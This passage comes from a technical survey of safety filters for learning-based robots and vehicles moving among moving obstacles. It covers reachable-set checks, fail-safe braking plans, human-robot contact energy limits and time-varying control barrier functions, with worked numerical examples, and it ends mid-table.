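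Suppose the obstacle has moved away a little by the end of that second, so that its second edge is at x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 9.1. The left side of the condition stays the same, and the limit rises by 1.1 to 0.8, so the original action, at 0.72, now passes. The filter changes one number and does not recompute any reachable set.

### Why motion adds so little

The robot's reachable set depends on the robot's state, inputs and disturbances, not on the obstacles' positions. The filter makes the same interval-by-interval comparisons for moving and stationary obstacles, except that a moving obstacle's region changes from one interval to the next.

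This works only if the obstacle has no physical effect on the robot. A drone flying through another drone's downwash, for example, would need a larger reachable set. The obstacle's predicted region must also be valid whichever action the robot takes. Set-based prediction meets this requirement as long as the obstacle stays within its assumed limits, but a prediction that depends on how people react to the robot might not.

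Methods that compute backwards from the unsafe set lack this advantage because their result changes whenever the unsafe set does. However, Derajić avoids this problem for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability by using the robot's position relative to the obstacle.

Moving obstacles also add computation to the forward method, which needs more as the number of overlapping pairs grows. With 20 time intervals and five nearby cars, there could be up to 100 pairs, and if each region has four sides, the optimisation needs up to 400 on/off variables. But neighbouring intervals tend to produce nearly identical conditions, so the filter can merge them into one that is slightly stricter than either. In the traffic tests of Kochdumper and colleagues, merging reduced the average optimisation time from 43 to 35 milliseconds and resulted in one fewer successful drive out of 1,925.

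### Adding the robot's body, sensor errors and delays

This filter accounts for the robot's body by enlarging the reachable set instead of the obstacle. For a car, it adds every point of the car's rectangle, rotated to match its heading. The heading depends on the chosen input, so the formula for the occupied region contains the α factors too.

The filter could treat a point's position on the body as another uncertain β, but a car is several metres long, and this would often rule out far too many actions. Kochdumper and colleagues instead eliminate the body's factors from the conditions algebraically. Suppose that α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₁²α₃ ≤ 1.5 must hold for every α₃ between −1 and 1. The worst case is α₃ = 1, which leaves α₁² + α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5. (The paper has this last inequality the wrong way round. With α₁ = α₂ = 0, the original condition holds for every α₃, but the printed result rejects it.)

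Measurement errors are easier to handle. The filter starts from a small region around the measured state and represents that region's extent with β factors, as it does for disturbances.

Holding one input constant for the whole horizon would be very restrictive, since a car can't change lanes and straighten up with the steering wheel at a fixed angle. The filter can instead divide the horizon into segments, each with its own constant input. In the artificial example, two segments are enough to give a larger reachable set than an input that varies as a quadratic function of time. For a car in traffic, Kochdumper and colleagues also include a feedback controller that corrects deviations as they arise, so disturbances enlarge the set less.

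Finally, the calculation takes time. At 20 m/s, a car travels 86 centimetres in 43 milliseconds. The filter can reserve a fixed computing time, predict every state the car could be in when that time is up, and start the check from those states. If the check has produced no answer by then, the car continues with its last verified plan or carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre. Kochdumper and colleagues describe this procedure, but Krasowski notes that their filter assumes instantaneous computation and leaves the extension to future work.

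### Tests in traffic and on a small car

In 2022, Kochdumper and colleagues tested the filter in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of test problems for automated driving. The SPOT tool predicted where the other road users could go. The agent had trained without a filter, and the researchers compared its driving with and without one.

| | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
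| Agent alone | 10 | 1,907 |
| Agent with filter | 0 | 1,925 |

In one scenario, the agent without the filter changed lanes too early and hit a truck. With the filter, it changed lanes later and reached its goal. The filter planned 0.8 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.4 seconds, and the optimisation took 43 milliseconds on average.

Even without the filter, the agent collided in only 0.5 per cent of scenarios. A run of 2,000 drives without a collision shows only that the collision rate is below about 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Any stronger safety claim has to rest on the proof. The higher number of goals reached is perhaps more interesting, because one would expect a cautious filter to reduce it. At most ten of the 18 additional successes can be drives that had previously ended in a crash, so the filter must also have helped in drives that had not crashed.

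A car travelling at 20 m/s cannot stop within 0.8 seconds, even with full braking. The check therefore shows only that the car will not collide within the horizon, and another method has to keep it safe after that.

Kochdumper and colleagues also ran the filter on an F1tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. They estimated the bounds on its disturbances and measurement errors from recorded drives. The car crashed into an obstacle without the filter, but drove round it and reached the goal when the filter was on. The optimisation took 140 milliseconds on average, with a horizon of two seconds.

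The experiment shows that the method can run on real hardware, but it was not a demanding test. The commanded speed was at most 0.5 m/s, so the car moved no more than about 7 centimetres during an average calculation. The obstacle was also stationary, so the evidence that this filter works with moving obstacles comes from simulation. Krasowski calls for more thorough testing on physical systems.

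### Checking a plan instead of an input

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)*, had already built a filter that computes reachable sets for many possible actions at once. Their agent chooses a short plan, described by a few numbers such as a target speed, and a conventional controller makes the robot follow it. The filter can therefore use a much simpler model. It needs the set of positions that the plans pass through, plus a margin for the robot's body and for how far it may stray from its plan.

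Shao and colleagues compute both parts in advance, using plain zonotopes. When the agent picks a plan, the filter fixes the corresponding factors and checks whether the remaining set touches an obstacle. If it does, the filter samples other plans and uses the safe one closest to the agent's choice. Every plan ends with the robot at rest, so if no sampled plan is safe, the robot continues its previous plan and stops.

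On a 500-metre obstacle course, a simulated car with the filter reached its goal in all 500 test runs, while an agent trained without a filter crashed in 17.6 per cent of runs. In a tunnel full of obstacles, a simulated drone with the filter reached the end in 83.4 per cent of runs and stopped safely in the rest.

The weak point of the guarantee is the margin it allows for the robot straying from its plan. Shao and colleagues estimate this margin by simulating extreme combinations of starting states and plans, an approach they justify with a simplified model of the robot's actuators. Their safety proof assumes that the margin is large enough. The number of simulations also grows exponentially with the number of states.

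Kochdumper and colleagues compared the two filters on the drone task, using the same trained agent in 100 tunnels. Both filters intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps. The average correction was about 7 per cent smaller with their filter than with the older one (1.13 m/s compared with 1.22 m/s). Both filters used the simplified planning model, which is linear in the input, so the test gives little information about the benefits of polynomial zonotopes. It mostly shows the gain from calculating the nearest safe action instead of picking the best from a sample.

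### Building the sets from data

Both methods need a model of the robot. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues replaced this model with recorded data in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022). For each robot, they collected 500 time steps (50 seconds) of motion under random commands. At every step of a plan, their filter fits a linear model to these data, then enlarges the predicted set to allow for noise, errors in the fit and behaviour between the recorded points.

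To check for a collision, the filter calculates how far it must stretch or shrink the factors of the two sets for the sets to just touch. If no stretching is needed, the sets overlap. The filter then finds the small change to the action that would move the sets apart fastest, makes that change, recomputes the reachable set and checks again. Kochdumper and colleagues criticise this repeated recomputation as demanding, and their own method avoids it.

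In the experiments of Selim and colleagues, the black-box filter was nevertheless faster than the trajectory safeguard, averaging 60 milliseconds per step for a simulated quadrotor, compared with 261. It also reached 76 per cent of goals, compared with 66 per cent for the safeguard, and neither filter let the drone collide. For a six-rotor drone in wind, the safeguard had collisions in 2 per cent of runs and the black-box filter had none. The black-box filter probably did better because it used data recorded in the same wind, whereas the safeguard relied on a model prepared in advance.

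The black-box filter's guarantee depends on how quickly the robot's behaviour can change between recorded points. Selim and colleagues estimate this from the data and found by experiment that 500 time steps were enough. The filter also checks only instants a tenth of a second apart. The quadrotor reached 7.9 m/s, so it could travel almost 80 centimetres between checks.

This filter does not search for the safe action closest to the agent's choice. A later version does, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022), but it assumes that the robot's dynamics are linear and replaces the reachable sets with boxes.

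Both research groups tested their filters only with stationary obstacles, although they note that predictions of other agents' motion could extend the filters to moving obstacles. This change looks simple for the trajectory safeguard because it already has a separate condition for each obstacle and time interval. Of these filters, only the one by Kochdumper and colleagues was tested with moving obstacles, in traffic scenarios.

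### Where the caution comes from

A filter based on reachable sets can reject safe actions for several reasons. The reachable set is an over-approximation, and the algorithm calculates its error for all inputs together, even though the robot will use only one. Pushing the sides of an obstacle outwards can enlarge its corners more than necessary. The filter also checks only certain kinds of control, such as two constant segments, so it misses safe manoeuvres that need other kinds.

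In the artificial example, the disturbance can change x₁ by at most 0.01 in one second, but the computed set allows for 0.1 because of the approximation. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that the filter can make all these errors as small as desired by using shorter time steps, splitting the sets and allowing more control segments. Each of these takes more computing time.

None of this shrinks the region that the obstacle could occupy. After 0.8 seconds, the acceleration-bounded set of another car has a radius of 2.6 metres. In traffic, this uncertainty probably matters more than the error in the robot's own reachable set.

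### What the check costs

The filter has to compute reachable sets and then solve the optimisation problem. With the algorithm that Kochdumper and colleagues use, the time needed to compute a set grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables, so doubling that number makes the computation take about 32 times as long. To avoid computing sets while the robot is moving, they compute them beforehand for whole groups of starting states, then extract the part that applies to the current state.

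| Robot | Horizon | Precomputed sets | Average optimisation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1tenth car | 2 s | 5 | 140 ms |
| Simulated car in traffic | 0.8 s | 60 | 43 ms |
| Simulated drone moving in a vertical plane | 0.5 s | 256 | 4 ms |

The number of precomputed sets grows exponentially with the number of state variables that affect how the vehicle handles. For a car, these don't include position and heading. The drone's optimisation is fast mainly because its safe region is convex, so the filter doesn't need to compare passing an obstacle on one side with passing it on the other.

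Mixed-integer programs can take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The filter can simplify the problem by replacing the products and powers of α with the range of values they could take, which makes every condition linear. This is still safe but can be much more conservative. In the artificial example, the condition for the second edge becomes 2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ ≤ −2.31. The nearest allowed action is about (−0.53, 0.62), and the correction is three times as large as without the simplification. The example system is strongly nonlinear and its range of inputs is wide, so the extra correction should usually be smaller for a car planning less than a second ahead. The filter can also test the agent's action against the original conditions first and simplify them only if the action fails.

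### Improvements since 2022

Much of the recent work tries to reduce the computation required without making the sets much larger. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) uses zonotopes whose factors must also satisfy linear equations. These sets can represent any convex polytope (one without dents), and the filter can check whether two sets overlap by solving a linear program. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) represents the set of safe actions as a polytope instead of a zonotope. A polytope does not have to be symmetric, so it can fit an irregular set more closely.

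The yes-or-no choices are harder to remove. *Trusted Polytopic Action Sets for Fast Planning in Underactuated Systems* (2026) links actions to states through a linear map and separates the reachable set from an obstacle with a single flat boundary. The planner can then use a linear program to find the reachable state closest to a target. However, the boundary fixes which side of the obstacle the robot passes on, so finding a safe path around the other side requires a separate calculation.

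*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) checks that the robot's next reachable set lies entirely inside a control invariant set, a set of states from which the robot can always stay safe. This requires only one step of prediction and no long list of obstacle conditions. But the invariant set must be computed first, and it changes as obstacles move.

Other researchers have changed how the filter corrects an action. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, point out that projection moves unsafe actions to the edge of the safe set, so a robot arm may repeatedly come close to a collision. Their filter instead shortens the proposed movement without changing its direction. They also argue that reachability filters that use simplified robot models are too cautious for work such as grasping objects in a cluttered space. With their method, the arm lost less than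 half as much performance as with a state-of-the-art safeguard. However, the guarantee is probabilistic, and the method assumes that the objects around the arm are practically stationary.

*Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (2025) uses graphics processors to compute collision-free regions for robot arms faster, but it has a similar limitation because it assumes that obstacles stay still while the robot plans and moves. In a review of reachable sets for driving, *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) lists memory use and computing time in complex environments as open problems, along with dependence on accurate predictions.

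*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to driving decisions that a large language model makes in moving traffic. It computes which states the car could reach by following a decision and excludes those that other vehicles might occupy at the same time. It also predicts each vehicle's most likely path, but uses these paths only to discard options that would break traffic rules. The collision check relies on set-based predictions, so its guarantee covers every movement of the other vehicles that the assumed rules and vehicle models allow.

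## Staying safe after the plan ends

A filter that checks only the next two seconds can't rule out a crash in the third, and by then the crash may be unavoidable. A longer horizon doesn't solve this, because it still ends at some point, and the regions that obstacles might occupy keep growing until they cover the road.

The remedy is to accept a plan only if it ends in a state from which the robot can stay safe without a new plan. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021), for example, requires the car to reach a set of states where a known control rule keeps it safe indefinitely.

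### Keeping the last plan that passed

A fail-safe manoeuvre is a plan verified in advance, such as braking to a stop, that the robot follows when the filter finds no new safe plan. The filter repeats four steps:

1. Predict the state the robot will be in when its current step ends.
2. Starting from that state, take the agent's proposed action for one step and add a fail-safe manoeuvre after it.
3. Check the whole sequence against the regions that obstacles could occupy, and check that the robot can stay safe in the final state.
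4. If the sequence passes, carry out the agent's action for that one step. Otherwise, carry out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the last sequence that passed.

If each step lasts 0.4 seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s would check 0.4 seconds of the agent's driving followed by 2.5 seconds of braking. It would normally drive only the first 0.4 seconds, because by then it would have a new sequence.

To prove that this works, we show by induction that the robot starts every step with a plan that avoids all obstacles and ends in a safe state. This is true at first if the robot is parked somewhere safe. Suppose it is true at the start of some later step. If the new sequence passes the check, the robot has a new plan that meets these conditions. If the sequence fails, the robot still has the rest of the old plan, which remains safe because the filter checked it against everything the obstacles could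 do within their assumed limits. Either way, the robot starts the next step with such a plan.

The proof doesn't depend on the agent, so the agent can be untrained or even act at random. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which uses the same argument for a car near blind spots, states two assumptions: the car starts with a safe plan, and the reachable sets are exact or too large. The second assumption requires the robot to follow its plan to within the error that the filter allows for, and all obstacles, including any that the sensors have missed, to stay inside their predicted regions. The final state must also remain safe after the plan has ended, which is hard to justify when obstacles move.

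The choice of fail-safe manoeuvre affects how often the robot has to use it. Orzechowski and colleagues point out that gentle braking is more comfortable but requires a longer prediction, and they chose 4 m/s². A car at 15 m/s then needs 3.75 seconds to stop, twice as long as at 8 m/s². In that time the acceleration-bounded region of another car grows to a radius of 56 metres, compared with 14 metres during the harder stop. A filter that relies on gentle braking will therefore reject far more plans.

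### Allowing for computing time

The first step lets the robot follow its old plan while the filter works on the next one. Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues tested this on a Segway and a small electric vehicle in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019). In motion and localisation data, the predicted position was off by at most 0.1 metres, and their planner enlarges the obstacles to allow for this error. A slow computer makes the robot stop more often but doesn't make it unsafe.

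The sensors also need enough range. Vaskov and colleagues prove that a range of (T + τ)v + 2ε is sufficient, where T is the duration of a plan including the stop, τ is the planning time, v is the highest speed at which the robot and an obstacle could approach each other, and ε is the prediction error. If a robot and a pedestrian can each move at 2 m/s, a plan lasts 2 seconds, planning takes 0.5 seconds and the prediction error is 0.1 metres, a range of 10.2 metres is sufficient.

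### The safe distance behind a braking vehicle

Most cars cannot stop at the end of every two-second plan, and on a motorway they shouldn't have to. A car that follows another at a sufficient distance is also safe, because it can brake whenever the car ahead does.

Wang and Althoff make this precise with the invariably safe set. At a given time, this set contains every state from which the car can avoid collisions forever, under the assumptions made about other road users. It is the counterpart of the maximal safe set for moving obstacles, so it changes over time.

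Computing the whole set in real time is usually too slow, as the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Wang and Althoff instead compute a smaller set that lies inside it, using a method that Pek and Althoff proposed in 2018. For a car travelling at speed v behind a vehicle travelling at v_lead, the required gap is

v²/(2a) − v_lead²/(2a_lead) + δv,

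where a and a_lead are the hardest braking each can manage and δ is the reaction time of the car behind. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s follows a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the car takes 0.3 seconds to react. The car travels 9 metres before it starts braking and another 56.3 metres before it stops. The vehicle ahead stops in 39.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 9 + 56.3 − 39.1, or about 26 metres.

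The formula compares only the points where the two vehicles stop, so it is valid only if the car behind cannot brake harder than the one ahead. If the vehicle ahead could brake at only 4 m/s², the formula would give a gap of zero, although a car closing in at 5 m/s with no gap would hit it immediately. Wang and Althoff also reduce a in bends, because cornering uses some of the tyres' grip. In a bend with a radius of 250 metres, with sideways acceleration also limited to 8 m/s², the safe distance in the example rises to about 33 metres.

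When the car moves into another lane, it must also leave enough room for the vehicle behind. If that vehicle is travelling at 35 m/s with the same brakes and reaction time, it needs about 31 metres. The car can therefore enter only a gap of at least 57 metres plus its own length.

The filter applies these distances to the end of the plan, two seconds ahead. For the vehicle in front, it uses the nearest position and the lowest speed that the prediction allows. It then looks for the accelerations closest to the agent's choice that keep the car out of all predicted regions and bring it into the safe set. To keep this optimisation fast, Wang and Althoff cut the safe set down to a convex shape. Their method for this was 85 times faster than a general-purpose one and removed less of the set.

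### When another road user hits a stopped robot

No planner can rule out every collision with a moving obstacle. Vaskov and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway surrounded by other cars moving at the same speed, any of which could swerve into it. A stationary robot can also be hit, so calling a stopped state "safe" requires a rule about what others must do.

In traffic, that rule can come from the law, as in Wang and Althoff's legal safety. Drivers behind must keep their distance, so the car may brake hard in its own lane without checking whether the vehicle behind can stop. It may not cut in front of someone and then brake hard without that check.

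Vaskov and colleagues use a simpler guarantee that doesn't depend on traffic law. A robot is not at fault if it never touches an obstacle while moving, and a stationary robot is never at fault. They report that their planner met this standard in thousands of simulations and in demonstrations on both robots.

This definition is easy to check but crude. A braking car is at fault if a lorry runs into it while it is still rolling at 1 m/s, but not if the lorry arrives half a second later, when the car has stopped. A robot that never moves satisfies the definition, and so does one that stops on a level crossing. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2024) acknowledges that stopping may be unsafe and mentions two stricter options: leave surrounding vehicles enough time to stop too, or end every plan in an invariant set. As Vaskov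 and colleagues note, a rule about leaving others room requires assumptions about how they react. *RADIUS* (2023) instead weakens the guarantee by allowing a chosen probability of hitting something while moving.

The value of a not-at-fault guarantee depends on where the robot stops. Someone who bumps into a stationary robot arm will probably be fine, but a car that stops in the fast lane is in serious danger, regardless of who is legally at fault. According to the contingency planning review, a fail-safe manoeuvre can itself provoke a collision when others don't comply.

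### Robot arms that stop before a person can touch them

Stopping is most useful as a fail-safe manoeuvre for robot arms, since they are usually fixed in place and can stop in a fraction of a second. Thumm and Althoff's filter for a six-joint arm relies on stopping. The agent picks a new target position for the joints every 0.2 seconds. In between, the filter repeatedly checks one more short movement towards the target, followed by a full stop. It encloses each part of the arm and of the person's body in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) that contains everywhere that part could be before the arm has stopped. The movement is safe if none of the arm's capsules touches any of the person's. The check takes half a millisecond on average.

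The arm brakes along the path it was already following, so the filter changes the arm's speed but not its route. When the person moves away, the arm can speed up again and continue.

Thumm and Althoff tested the filter in simulation with a recording of a person who walks up to a workbench and uses a wrench. With randomly chosen goals, an agent without the filter had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes. An agent with the filter had none, and both agents reached about 65 per cent of their goals. In about 10 per cent of the filtered agent's episodes, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the guarantee permits. The remaining 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

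In a second experiment, the person always stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unfiltered agent still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training and never learned to reach the goal, while the filtered agent learned to go round the person. Both experiments used the same recording, shifted by up to 20 centimetres and one second, and the simulated person could not react to the arm. The experiments show that the filter works as designed, but give little idea of how it would perform with a real colleague.

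### Allowing gentle contact

A robot arm that must stop before every possible contact spends much of its time waiting. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this requirement with a filter called SARA shield, revised in 2025. The filter allows the arm to be moving when it touches someone if its kinetic energy is too low to injure the part of the body it touches.

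The limit on contact energy depends on whether the person can move away, because a hand pinned against a table is much easier to hurt than one in free space. For a tool with a hard edge, the limit is 0.02 joules if the robot arm could clamp the hand and 0.375 joules if not. With an effective mass of 4.3 kg, those energies correspond to speeds of about 10 and 42 centimetres per second.

The filter therefore has to rule out clamping before it can use the higher limit. It can do this if the person's reachable region doesn't touch the table, if the space between arm and table is wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the table. It makes similar checks for clamping between two parts of the arm.

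Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks next to a stationary arm, then simulated the arm's progress with different filters. The table shows its progress with sharp tools as a share of its progress with no filter.

| Filter | Progress |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% |
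| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.5% |

The third row of the table shows the method of Thumm and Althoff. On a real arm, progress was 93.7 per cent with the new filter and 55.9 per cent with that older method. For blunt tools in simulation, the result was 92.6 per cent, almost the same as in the table. The ten-point gain from ruling out clamping is puzzling there, because the paper's energy limits for blunt contacts are the same with or without clamping.

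The researchers also drove the arm into a force sensor 100 times, using four tool shapes and the force limits for five body parts, and no impact exceeded the permitted force. To test contacts without clamping, they let the arm hit a pendulum and calculated the energy from how high the pendulum swung. All the results were below the limits. This test is less convincing because at higher speeds the pendulum received much less energy than expected, which suggests that some of the arm's energy went elsewhere in the impact.

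Like the old guarantee, the new one assumes that people approach no faster than a set speed, now 1.6 m/s, but it also assumes that they don't actively move into a harmful contact. The energy limits cover only the arm's own motion, so if a worker swings a hand into a moving arm, the impact could be harder than the filter allows for.

A later paper, *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), applies the same approach to diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and produce a series of movements at a time. The filter joins these movements into one smooth path, checks it 1,000 times a second and brakes along it when necessary. In three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table, the arm succeeded 72 per cent of the time on average when gentle contact was allowed and 69 per cent when it had to stop before contact. With a filter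 based on a control barrier function, it succeeded 4 per cent of the time.

That enormous gap comes more from how the filters intervene than from the moving obstacles. The barrier function pushed the arm off its path and into positions that were absent from the policy's training. A policy trained together with such a filter might do better. A barrier function can also slow an arm down without diverting it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds one from the smallest distance between the arm and the person during a worst-case stop, and one of its two controllers keeps the arm within a narrow tube around its path.

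Römer and colleagues' filtered controller also succeeded less often than an unsafe controller, which succeeded 91 per cent of the time. The filter may not be the cause, because a setup labelled "off", apparently their own controller without the filter, succeeded only 70 per cent of the time.

Other recent work changes how the filter predicts the person's movement, or uses its limits to assess a finished system. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces the person's reachable set in SARA shield with a camera-based prediction and conformal regions. This removes the need to assume a maximum speed for people, but makes the safety guarantee probabilistic. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses the energy limits to assess a learning-based robot that had worked in a factory. The robot's peak energy was 0.295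 joules, below the 0.49 joules allowed for a blunt impact on a hand. To meet the limit for a face, it would have to slow to about 43 per cent of its normal speed near people, instead of 70 per cent.

Collisions are still common in harder tests. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a filter for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66 to 27 per cent, and the share with a recorded contact with the hazard from 54 to 13 per cent.

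### When no safe plan exists

If the filter finds no new plan while everyone keeps to the assumptions, the last accepted plan is still valid and the robot follows it. The driving system in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) prepares for this by requiring every driving behaviour to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its normal plan.

If someone has broken an assumption, however, the last plan may be unsafe too. In the motorway example, the car was 26 metres behind a vehicle that was assumed to brake at no more than 8 m/s². If that vehicle hits something and decelerates at twice that rate, it stops after 19.5 metres instead of 39, and the car behind runs into it at about 18 m/s (64 km/h) despite braking as hard as it can.

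For such cases, Wang and Althoff suggest an emergency planner meant to make the collision less severe, but it comes with no guarantee. Enlarging the offending driver's predicted region doesn't restore the guarantee, because it may leave the car with no maneuver verified as safe.

### Backup policies instead of reachable sets

Model predictive shielding is a simpler way to apply the same rule. As Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues describe it in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designer provides a backup policy, such as "brake as hard as possible". Before each action, the filter simulates the action and then the backup policy for a fixed number of steps. If the simulated robot reaches a safe resting state without entering a forbidden one, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The safety proof is the same induction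 as before.

A policy that can only brake will stop in front of an obstacle even when there is room to go round it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore add a planner that searches for a better route and brakes only if it finds none. Braking must still work from every state along the route. Across 13 benchmarks, their filter intervened 76 per cent less often than the original version, and the agents received 29 per cent more reward.

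However, the simulation follows only one future, and the proof assumes that this future is certain. That assumption is reasonable for a known robot among fixed obstacles. With a pedestrian nearby, the simulation would have to predict exactly where they will walk, and the proof fails if they turn unexpectedly. The resting state may also become unsafe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need to know the robot's dynamics exactly. Its filter learns a statistical model from the robot's motion and allows an action if the backup policy would very probably return the robot to an invariant set. The permitted risks add up over time, so keeping the total below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps requires each check to succeed with a probability of 99.999 per cent. The method models obstacles as fixed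 regions, so it handles uncertainty about the robot but not about how obstacles might move.

Designers could extend either filter to moving obstacles by replacing the simulated future with reachable sets for the robot and set-based predictions for everything around it. The result would be much like the fail-safe procedure at the start of this section and would depend just as much on how others behave.

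## Why a barrier function is hard to write for a moving obstacle

A filter based on a control barrier function (CBF) has little to compute, because the designer has already accounted for the future in the function h. Kochdumper and colleagues nevertheless chose reachable sets, and gave four objections to barrier functions:

1. A suitable function is often hard to find, especially when obstacles move.
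2. Barrier functions are often too cautious, because they usually exclude many states that are in fact safe.
3. The method is often limited to robots whose equations are linear in the input. For other robots, finding the smallest correction becomes a non-convex problem, which is much harder to solve.
4. Input constraints, disturbances and measurement errors are difficult to include.

The paper gives no examples. Its objection about linear inputs is unrelated to moving obstacles, and it is an odd one to raise because the paper's own filter often has to solve a non-convex problem too.

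Disturbances also matter with fixed obstacles, but they show why a barrier function is hard to write. Sawarkar, Sangeerth and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding Mode Control for Safe Trajectory Tracking with Moving Obstacles Avoidance*, add a term to the CBF condition that covers the worst possible disturbance, as long as it acts through the robot's inputs and has a known bound. For the car approaching a wall, the barrier h = d − v²/16 assumes that the car can brake at up to 8 m/s². Suppose the brakes may deliver 0.5 m/s² less than the filter commands. At 20 m/s, h could then fall 1.25 m/s faster than calculated, so the filter has to add that much margin to the condition. But at the edge of the safe set the car is already braking as hard as it can, so the designer has to rebuild h for a braking rate of 7.5 m/s², which raises the stopping distance from 25 to 26.7 metres.

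Adding a term to the condition is easy, but the old barrier function may no longer satisfy it. An obstacle's motion has the same effect, usually a much larger one.

### The condition with time included

When an obstacle moves, the safety margin h(x, t) depends on time as well as on the state, and the safe set at time t contains the states where h(x, t) ≥ 0. The function h is a time-varying CBF if, for every state x in the region of interest and every time t,

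sup over u in U of [∂h/∂t + ∇h·f(x, u)] ≥ −α(h(x, t)).

The term ∇h·f(x, u) is the rate at which changes in the robot's state change the margin. The term ∂h/∂t is the rate at which the obstacle's motion changes the margin with the robot's state held fixed. If the obstacle is approaching, ∂h/∂t is negative, and the robot's motion has to make up for it. If the obstacle is fixed, ∂h/∂t is zero, which leaves the ordinary CBF condition.

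Working out the two terms usually takes a few lines of calculus. The hard part is proving that, at every state and time, some allowed input satisfies the inequality. Without this proof, the filter may work normally until the robot reaches a state where no allowed input does. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the filter cannot produce an action.

In *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) show how easy it is to write a time-varying barrier. Their filter keeps a four-legged robot clear of every point its laser scanner detects. It draws an ellipse around the robot and gives each point a function that is positive when the point is outside the ellipse. These functions change with time even in an empty room, because the ellipse turns with the robot. The filter combines them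 into one smooth function that can be positive only if all of them are, so a single inequality covers the whole scan.

The paper then treats the combined function as a time-varying CBF, without proving that an allowed velocity always satisfies the condition. For example, if a long, narrow robot midway between two walls turns sideways fast enough, no allowed velocity satisfies it. Both margins shrink at the same rate, and moving away from one wall means moving towards the other. The filter can change the robot's velocity but not its rotation. The derivation also assumes that the obstacles are static, so ∂h/∂t does not include their motion.

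The robot nevertheless operated reliably in underground field tests, even around moving obstacles. States without a solution may be rare at the speed of a walking robot, but the tests cannot rule them out.

Proving that a barrier function works takes much more work than writing the function. In *SC3BF*, Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu (2026) prove that their barrier function always leaves a car-like robot an allowed input. They calculate how fast the margin could fall if the robot neither accelerated nor steered, then show that acceleration and steering can always make up for it. The proof fills several pages of appendices, even though it is for a simplified car and a disc-shaped obstacle moving at constant velocity. It also needs separate rules for a robot that is touching the obstacle, because the formula for the margin's rate of change breaks down there. They also point out that the proof for an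 earlier function of the same kind assumes a minimum speed and a minimum gap, neither of which its controller enforces.

### A robot and an oncoming obstacle

Suppose a robot on a straight track moves at v = 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to a = 5 m/s² in either direction. An obstacle is coming towards it at w = 5 m/s, and the distance between them is d.

Suppose a robot is moving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle that is approaching it at 5 m/s, and the robot can brake at 5 m/s². The barrier for a fixed obstacle is h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the gap, v is the robot's speed and a is its maximum braking rate. This puts the edge of the safe set at 10 metres. If the robot starts to brake fully at that distance, the gap after t seconds is 10 − 15t + 2.5t² metres. The gap reaches zero after 0.76 seconds, while the robot is still moving forwards at 6.2 m/s.

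Near h = 0, no amount of braking satisfies the time-varying condition for this h. When the robot brakes at b m/s², h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/a) − w. The term −w is ∂h/∂t, which is −5 m/s whatever the robot does. Full braking makes the other term zero, so the highest possible rate is −5 m/s, but at h = 0 the condition requires a rate of at least zero. If α(h) = h per second, the robot can satisfy the condition only while h is at least 5 metres. If it is still moving faster than 2.5 m/s when h falls to 5 metres, it can no longer avoid the collision.

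The correct function uses the closing speed v + w in place of v. Its rate of change is −(v + w)(1 − b/a), which is zero under full braking, so the condition always has a solution. The edge of the safe set is now at 15²/10 = 22.5 metres. A robot that brakes fully from there stops after two seconds, with 2.5 metres left. It then has to reverse, and one second later it is backing away at the obstacle's speed just as the gap reaches zero.

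This still assumes the obstacle's speed stays constant. If the obstacle may also accelerate at up to c = 2 m/s², the robot can be sure of reducing the closing speed at only a − c = 3 m/s².

| What the obstacle may do | Barrier function | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | d − v²/(2a) | 10 m |
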